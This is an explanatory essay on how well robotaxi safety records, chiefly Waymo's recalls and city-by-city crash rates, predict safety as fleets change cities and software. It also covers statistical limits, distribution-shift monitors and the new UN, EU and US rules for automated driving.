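Waymo's public crash statistics combine all its vehicles and software versions. If 7.5% of the miles came from one vehicle type that crashed twice as often as the rest, the overall rate would rise by only 7.5%. Waymo argues that smaller groups would give less certain results, and notes that studies of older safety technology also combine versions. It relies on tests before each release to check that a new version is safe.

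### Closed freeways, school buses and a utility pole

A recall of a robotaxi usually means that the company reports a defect to NHTSA and installs new software. Popa (2026), in *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, counts six by Waymo up to June 2026. Four of them involved quite different situations:

| Recall | Condition | What the cars did | Fix | Known cases |
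|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024, 444 cars | A tow truck pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle in Phoenix | Hit the pickup | New software | Two cars, minutes apart |
| June 2024, 672 cars | A wooden utility pole at road level in a Phoenix alley | Hit the pole at low speed | New software and a corrected map | One |
| December 2025, 3,067 cars | School buses letting children on or off | Drove past the bus | New software | About 20 in Austin alone |
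| June 2026, 3,871 cars | Closed freeway work zones | Drove past closure signs and into the zone | Pause in freeway service and new software | At least 13 |

Waymo's June 2026 recall covered nearly its whole US fleet. The company had opened freeway rides to the public only about seven months earlier, in California and Arizona. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that passed signs marking a ramp as closed. Miller (2026), in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, reports a pause in freeway service and a software update.

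By early August, Waymo was preparing driverless freeway tests in Dallas, which it called the final step before offering those routes to the public. This suggests the company considered the problem manageable, but does not show that the new software handles closed ramps correctly.

The school bus problem recurred after Waymo updated the software in every car to fix it. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car stop beside a school bus and then drive around the front of it. Waymo finished updating its fleet in November and filed the recall in December, but the Austin school district reported further violations after the update.

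The cars in a robotaxi fleet all run closely related software, so one defect can affect thousands of them, and a successful fix can reach the entire fleet within days. By contrast, a human driver who misreads a closure sign does not make other drivers more likely to misread it.

### Whether distribution shift caused these failures

The recall records show what the cars did and which remedy the company chose. The claim that distribution shift caused the failures is an inference, more plausible for some failures than for others.

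The towed pickup is the best candidate for a failure to generalise. Waymo said its cars mispredicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions. Few vehicles travel backwards at an angle across two lanes, so the situation was probably rare in the training data, but Waymo did not publish how many similar examples the data contained.

In the utility pole case, the company said the software had assigned the pole too low a score for the damage a collision would cause, and the map did not include the hard edge of the road in the alley. Neither fault requires a change in distribution, because a pole with the wrong damage score is a hazard in any city.

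School buses are common and look similar across the United States. In the Atlanta case, the car stopped before it drove around the bus. It may have detected the bus correctly and then applied the wrong rule about when to move again, in which case training on more pictures of school buses would not necessarily correct the error.

The freeway closures leave several explanations open:

- The training data may have contained too few closed ramps.
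- The map may have shown the ramp as open, and the software may have trusted the map over the signs.
- The sensors may have detected the signs or cones too late at freeway speed.
- The planning software may have detected the closure but found no rule that told it to stop.
- A remote worker may have given the car wrong information. Waymo's cars can ask staff for help in difficult or rare situations.

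The driving logs could help narrow down the cause. If the detector registered the closure sign in time, the fault lay later in the system. Waymo could also rerun the car's approach to the closure in simulation, changing only the map. If the car then stopped, the old map would be the likely cause. Models in the CARLA simulator also drove into fully blocked roads, but they may have done so for a different reason.

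### Crash rates in five cities

Waymo compares the crash rates of its cars and human drivers, using a method its own researchers developed and published in peer-reviewed journals. The latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

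The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties and covers only passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads. Waymo then adjusts it for where in each city its cars drive, which is importance weighting applied to districts instead of individual inputs. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is three per million miles. If robotaxis do three quarters of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is five per million miles.

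The table gives the results for crashes with any reported injury, whoever was at fault. The crash counts follow from Waymo's published rates and mileages. The 95% intervals reflect only random variation in those counts and assume that crashes are independent:

| | Million miles | Crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 0.56 (0.42–0.74) | 1.95 | −71% |
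| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 | 0.67 (0.50–0.87) | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 0.86 (0.66–1.12) | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 0.52 (0.26–0.93) | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 0.81 (0.33–1.67) | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 183 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human crash rate. Waymo's cars crash slightly more often in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but their percentage reduction relative to human drivers looks larger in San Francisco because the human benchmark is more than three times as high there. The percentage reduction is therefore a poor measure of how well the software transfers between cities.

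The robotaxi crash rate in Los Angeles is about 1.5 times the rate in Phoenix, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Los Angeles streets may be harder to drive, since human drivers' crash rate is also about 1.3 times as high there. Austin and Atlanta, which joined the service later, don't have clearly higher rates than the earlier cities, but their uncertainty intervals are wide. Austin's rate fell from 0.70 to 0.52 in three months because its mileage grew by a third while its crash count stayed at 11.

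Crashes causing serious injuries are too rare to compare by city. Waymo's figures imply three across the five cities combined, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Atlanta had none, but at the human rate it would have had only about two, with a roughly 15% chance of none.

There is also little sign that Waymo's safety results worsened as its fleet grew. Between the March and June 2026 updates, Waymo added 50.7 million miles and about 27 injury crashes, or 0.53 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.71 up to March. This assumes that Waymo did not reclassify many older crashes between the updates.

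Ten of the 15 cities are missing from the comparison because Waymo has driven too few miles there. These are the newest cities, where transfer problems would be most likely to appear. One of them is Denver, which has snowy winters. Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall, so the 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow.

### Outside checks and criticism

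The IIHS study from July 2026 is the most useful outside check. Eric Teoh and colleagues used crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in four cities. Companies report minor crashes that ordinary drivers would never report to the police, so the researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, then judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Only 22% of the 736 crashes from all companies met that standard.

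Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the remaining crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. If the human rate is taken as exact, random variation puts the reduction between roughly 59% and 75%. The result also depends on the researchers' judgement of individual crashes, but moderate disagreement would not reverse it, because Waymo would have needed about 200 such crashes to match the human rate.

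IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. It also found that results for police-reportable crashes varied by city, with 76% fewer in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

The San Francisco figure is far below Waymo's 90%, but the two measure different things. IIHS includes crashes that only damaged property, and its data end in 2024. Waymo's adjustment for dense districts also raises the human benchmark, which could explain some of the difference. IIHS did its own analysis but depended on Waymo for the mileage, and Waymo lists the institute's chief research officer among its research partners.

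Hawkins (2026) reports a further criticism from some safety advocates, who consider Waymo's data incomplete. Crash rates omit cases where a robotaxi blocks a fire engine without touching anything, and they include entering a closed work zone only if a collision follows. The published comparison also excludes freeways, the type of road involved in the June recall, because Waymo considers its freeway mileage too small to analyse separately.

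Waymo has better answers to some other objections. Injuries may be less frequent partly because its cars sometimes drive empty, but airbags work in empty cars too, and crashes with an airbag deployment are down by 82%. The human benchmark for injuries corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

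Quartz (2026) reports a criticism more relevant to generalisation, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Waymo responds that its human benchmark comes from the same areas. That makes the comparison fair for those areas, but it cannot predict the crash rate on an unmapped rural road. The low crash rates also result from the whole service, including its maps, its limits on where cars may go and its remote staff.

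### Baidu's fleet in China

Baidu's Apollo Go, one of the largest robotaxi services outside the United States, operates mostly in China. In late 2025 Baidu reported that the service was present in 22 cities and had covered more than 140 million driverless kilometres (about 87 million miles). It was still testing in some of those cities, so the city count is not directly comparable with Waymo's 15.

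Baidu also reported about one airbag deployment for every 10 million kilometres, or 0.16 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.29 if an airbag in any vehicle counts and 0.05 if only airbags in its own cars count. Baidu's rate is about half of Waymo's or about three times as high, depending on which definition Baidu used. Differences in traffic, speed and vehicle design would complicate the comparison even if the definitions matched. A human benchmark for the same Chinese streets would be more informative than comparing the two companies.

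## What a safety record can show when conditions change

Crash records such as Waymo's and Baidu's describe past driving. Regulators and passengers care more about how safe a fleet will be next year, when it may have entered new cities and installed several software updates. Predicting future safety from these records requires assumptions about what stays the same.

### Miles without a death

The simplest record is a fleet that has driven n miles without some event, such as a death. If the event has a constant rate of λ per mile and the miles are independent, the chance of no events in n miles is e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

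e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 1 million miles without a crash, the upper limit on the crash rate is 3 per million miles. The true rate could be much lower.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this rule to deaths on US roads. Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

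Other goals take even longer. The table gives the miles needed at 95% confidence:

| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human rate, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million |

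A single death would also raise the first total from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles therefore provide a lot of evidence about injuries but much less about deaths.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) defended the RAND calculation against a critic who called its assumptions simplistic. Strigini describes it as a straightforward inference that holds if the system and its use, including the environment and the pattern of driving, stay the same. The inference is sound, but the condition is unrealistic for a robotaxi fleet. If an operator installs new software every 20 million miles and counts only the latest version, a record with no deaths gives an upper limit of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. To count the older miles as well, the operator needs evidence that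 the new version is at least as safe as its predecessors, which those miles can't provide.

The safety record of human drivers, which serves as the benchmark, changes too. Kalra and Paddock note that the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

### The same software in a different mix of cities

A fleet's crash rate can change even if its software does not. A fleet might have 1 crash per million miles in city A and 5 in city B. If it drives 90% of its miles in A, its overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 crashes per million miles. If the operator expands in B until each city has half the miles, the overall rate more than doubles, to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.0, although the cars are as safe as before in each city.

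A change in where the cars drive can also hide a real decline in safety. Suppose the operator goes back to driving 90% of its miles in A and installs an update that raises both cities' crash rates by half, to 1.5 and 7.5. The overall rate still falls from 3.0 to 2.1, which looks like a 30% improvement.

Importance weighting can adjust a safety record for a change in conditions. The operator calculates a separate crash rate for each condition, then averages the rates, weighting each by the share of miles it expects to drive in that condition. With 9 crashes in 9 million miles in A and 5 crashes in 1 million miles in B, an operator planning to split its miles equally could predict, before expanding, that its overall rate would rise from 1.4 to 3.0 crashes per million miles. The prediction is less certain than the original rate, with a standard error of about 1.1 crashes per million miles compared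 with 0.4. Almost all of the prediction's uncertainty comes from the small sample in B.

Dividing the record by city may not be enough. If the fleet has driven in city B only by day and the expansion adds night service, the old rate for B no longer applies. The operator can also divide the record by light, weather and type of road, but each group then contains fewer crashes.

Reweighting fails for conditions the fleet has never driven in. Suppose 10% of future miles will be in snow, with an unknown crash rate of s per million miles. The overall rate will be 0.9 × 3.0 + 0.1s, which is 3.0 if s is 3 but 7.7 if s is 50. With zero miles in snow, the zero-event rule sets no upper limit on s. Even after 100,000 snowy miles without a crash, the limit is 30 per million miles, so the overall rate could be as high as 5.7.

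### Comparing road tests across weeks and regions

Not every change in conditions is as obvious as a new city. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, describe a way to find and correct less obvious changes in road-test recordings. The researchers work at Tsinghua University and DiDi, and published the study in August 2026. Their main dataset has about 177,000 clips, each 10 to 15 seconds long, in which another road user cuts in front of the test car. The method has four steps:

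1. Train a network to compress each clip into 64 numbers. Its inputs are the movements of the car and nearby road users, and the layout of the road.
2. Train a classifier to tell from these numbers which of two datasets a clip came from.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy, a, on new clips and calculate 2a − 1. If this is 0.10, some set of clips has a share at least 10 percentage points larger in one dataset than in the other, apart from sampling error.
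4. If the accuracy is roughly between 51% and 60%, find groups of similar clips that are more common in one dataset, and reweight them. A group that makes up 2% of the first dataset and 4% of the second gets a weight of 2.

The researchers kept the driving software the same in each comparison:

| Comparison | Classifier accuracy | 2a − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Different weeks, same region | 53.3% | 0.067 |
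| Different regions, same week | 66.5% | 0.330 |

The difference between regions is about five times the difference between weeks. That fits the prediction and driving tests, in which models lost accuracy in new cities.

The study measured performance as the share of clips in which a score for driving discomfort exceeded a threshold. The difference between weeks had little effect on this share, which was 6.24% in one period and 6.08% in the other. A detectable shift therefore need not change every measure of performance. For example, U-turns became more frequent, but this would leave the discomfort rate unchanged if they were about as uncomfortable as the average clip. The measure doesn't include crashes, so the result can't show that the shift had no effect on safety.

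Conversely, a tiny shift can greatly affect safety. Suppose one rare situation grows from 0.1% to 0.5% of clips and is 100 times as likely as any other to end in a crash. The overall crash rate rises by 36%, but even a perfect classifier could reach only 50.2% accuracy. The method would miss this shift because it treats anything below about 51% as no shift.

Lu and colleagues also tested the reweighting on all kinds of driving, with about 90,000 clips a day. Using the first day's event rate to predict the next two days gave errors of 4.2% and 6.5%, which reweighting reduced to 0.6% and 1.0%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because there may have been little real change to correct. The rates imply about 990, 1,034 and 1,059 events on the three days, and two days with the same true rate would typically differ by about 45 events by chance.

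The method has other limitations:

- It stops without reweighting if the classifier's accuracy is well above 60%, as it was between regions. It therefore offers no correction for the larger shifts that an operator meets when it expands.
- The network receives no camera images. It would miss rain on a lens unless the rain changed how vehicles moved.
- The results depend on how far the network compresses each clip. With 128 numbers instead of 64, the method found no groups to reweight.
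- The researchers want to compare software versions fairly, but a new version drives differently and so changes the clips themselves. Their tests all use one version at a time, which avoids this problem without solving it.

### Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs

Unlike reweighting, which happens after the drive, a run-time monitor compares sensor data with the training data during the drive and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. Some monitors score each input separately. Others compare the distribution of recent inputs with the training distribution, which takes time because it requires many inputs. At 50 km/h, a car travels 139 metres while a monitor collects ten seconds of images.

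In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist tested the second kind on driving images from the makers of nuScenes. SafeML measures the distance between two distributions in several ways. One is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between their cumulative curves. If 30% of training images and 75% of recent images fall below a given brightness, the gap there is 45 percentage points.

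Bergler and colleagues trained a network to classify cropped images of objects into 23 classes, then measured the distance between each class's training and test images. The network averaged 91% accuracy on the test images. Barriers had the lowest accuracy, at 76%, and an unusually large distance between their training and test images. The researchers conclude that distance is related to accuracy, so a car could use it to detect when its classifier has become unreliable.

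The experiment gives only limited support for that use. The researchers made their test set by randomly splitting part of the original dataset, so they did not test a deliberate change of city, weather or camera. Barriers may simply be a varied class that is hard to recognise anywhere. The method was also too slow to run in real time. The researchers had not chosen a distance at which the monitor should raise an alarm, so they could not measure how often it would miss cases or raise false alarms.

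Judging a monitor requires both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate because unfamiliar situations are rare. For example, a monitor might check the inputs once a second in a car that meets an unfamiliar situation in one second out of 10,000. If it detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of familiar seconds, then in a million seconds, or about 278 hours of driving, it raises 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, and misses 10 unfamiliar situations. That is one false alarm about every 17 minutes, and only about 8% of alarms are correct. With a higher alarm threshold, the monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more unfamiliar situations.

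An input's familiarity doesn't always indicate whether it is safe. A monitor that examines only inputs can't detect concept drift that leaves them unchanged, which retimed traffic lights might cause. It would also miss a planning error in which the car correctly recognises a school bus but breaks the rule about passing it.

### What a car can do after an alarm

A car has several possible responses to an alarm, each with its own problems:

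- **Slow down and leave more space.** Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h reduces the car's kinetic energy by 64% and gives its sensors more time. On a fast road, however, a slow car is itself a hazard.
- **Ask a remote worker.** This needs a good connection, and the car travels 14 metres every second at 50 km/h while it waits.
- **Hand control to a person in the car.** A robotaxi may have nobody who can drive, and someone who has not been watching the road needs time to understand the situation.
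- **Pull over or stop.** The car has to find a safe place and check for cyclists on the way, possibly with the same sensors and models that triggered the alarm.

Stopping in a lane can be more dangerous than continuing. Suppose a car stops on a freeway just beyond a bend, and a driver approaching at 110 km/h first sees it from 80 metres away. If the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, they need about 113 metres to stop, so they hit the car at about 77 km/h. Stopping in a tunnel, on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station creates other dangers.

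False alarms further weaken the case for stopping as a standard response. If only 8% of alarms are correct, and continuing in a familiar situation adds no risk, stopping reduces risk only if continuing in an unfamiliar situation is at least 12 times as dangerous as stopping. A good response therefore depends on the road and on how reliable the alarm is.

Alarms can also affect many cars at once. If a city gets its first snow and every car's monitor reacts the same way, hundreds of cars could stop within minutes and block emergency vehicles.

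UN rule-makers have used different terms for the car's response. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in an online archive of vehicle rules, describes a draft amendment that replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with fallback to a "mitigated risk condition". The new term is more realistic because it implies a lower risk, not necessarily the lowest possible one.

### What standards and UN rules require

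Two international standards cover different causes of danger. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation, such as a detector that fails in snow because its training data contained none. Ullrich and colleagues argue that SOTIF needs rethinking for systems that learn from data, because assumptions made during development no longer hold when operating data differ from development data. They call for monitoring throughout a system's life.

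UN rules now include such monitoring. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The rules consist of two instruments with broadly similar content: UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, for countries that write their own rules, such as the United States and China.

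The rules have four main parts:

- **Safety management:** The manufacturer must have processes for managing safety throughout the system's life, and auditors check them.
- **Testing:** The manufacturer has to combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads.
- **Safety case:** The manufacturer must present a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- **In-service monitoring:** After the launch, the manufacturer must monitor the system's performance and report certain occurrences to the authorities.

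The rules rely more on these processes than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft rules, also notes that they set no single performance threshold.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Under a notice issued on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

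Several details that matter for generalisation were still open in 2026. A May list of topics for further work, in GlobalAutoRegs, includes a common vocabulary for operational design domains, remote assistance, thresholds for system updates and the practical side of in-service monitoring. Update thresholds matter because changing a model's weights to fix one situation can affect its behaviour everywhere. In October, the European Commission proposed measurable criteria for reportable occurrences and an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

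Countries that recognise each other's approvals have to decide who checks local conditions. One proposal in GlobalAutoRegs would require an authority to notify the other countries concerned at least 30 days before it grants an approval covering several territories. Industry groups oppose compulsory notice but would share lists of the territories where a system complies with local requirements.

### National and European rules

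The European Union already had its own rules for automated driving. Regulation 2022/1426 requires a safety management system, sets criteria for judging whether manufacturers have covered the relevant traffic scenarios, and specifies which data manufacturers must report from vehicles in use.

China has drafted a binding national standard. 王 (2026) reports in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* that it was awaiting approval in June and adds standardised test scenarios. Such scenarios make systems easier to compare, but developers can also train for them, so a good score may reveal little about how a system performs in other situations.

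US federal standards have long focused on the vehicle rather than on how it drives. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) point out that an automated car could meet all of them and still drive into a wall. Operators must report crashes and fix safety defects, but these duties mostly take effect after something has gone wrong. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* announces new guidance to replace a 2017 document, chapter by chapter. An October list in GlobalAutoRegs (2026) includes possible chapters on work zones, safety cases and monitoring after deployment. Guidance does not bind manufacturers the way a standard does.

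### Whether these rules are enough

Supporters of the UN approach argue that fixed tests would soon be out of date and could never cover every condition. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supports the draft's focus on performance over prescriptive requirements. A safety case can also cover hazards specific to one city, and in-service reports can reveal problems that nobody expected. Kalra and Paddock (2016) similarly recommended rules that generate new evidence and change in response to it, because no feasible amount of test driving could settle the question of safety in advance.

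Critics can point out that the rules leave much to judgement. Autohaus' *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, from the German trade press, calls the demands on the cars' driving skill modest. Without a common threshold, two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same safety case. The link between reports and improvements also seems weak. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the European Commission proposed in April 2026 to remove the word "expected" from an explanation of reporting and system updates, to avoid implying an obligation.

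An operational design domain also gives little protection when the mix of conditions changes. It lists the conditions in which a car may drive, but not how often each occurs. If the domain covers dry urban roads at up to 50 km/h, both city A and city B could fall inside it, and the fleet's crash rate could rise from 1.4 to 3.0 without the cars leaving it. The domain may also fail to exclude an unfamiliar junction layout or a new type of vehicle, because whoever wrote it may not have thought of them.

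Safety reports can show the effect of changed conditions only if they include distances as well as events. Ten crashes in 2 million miles is ten times the rate of ten crashes in 20 million. To adjust a record for a different mix of conditions, an authority needs the miles and crashes for each city, road type, weather condition and software version. US federal crash-reporting rules do not require mileage. California requires mileage reports from test fleets and robotaxi services, but elsewhere outsiders may have to rely on distances that companies publish voluntarily.

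The rules therefore seem better suited to catching frequent failures in large fleets than rare failures in small ones. By the zero-event rule, a fleet must drive about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million miles. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in less than two months. A new operator with 100 cars, each driving as far as Waymo's, would need almost six years and would probably change its software many times before then.
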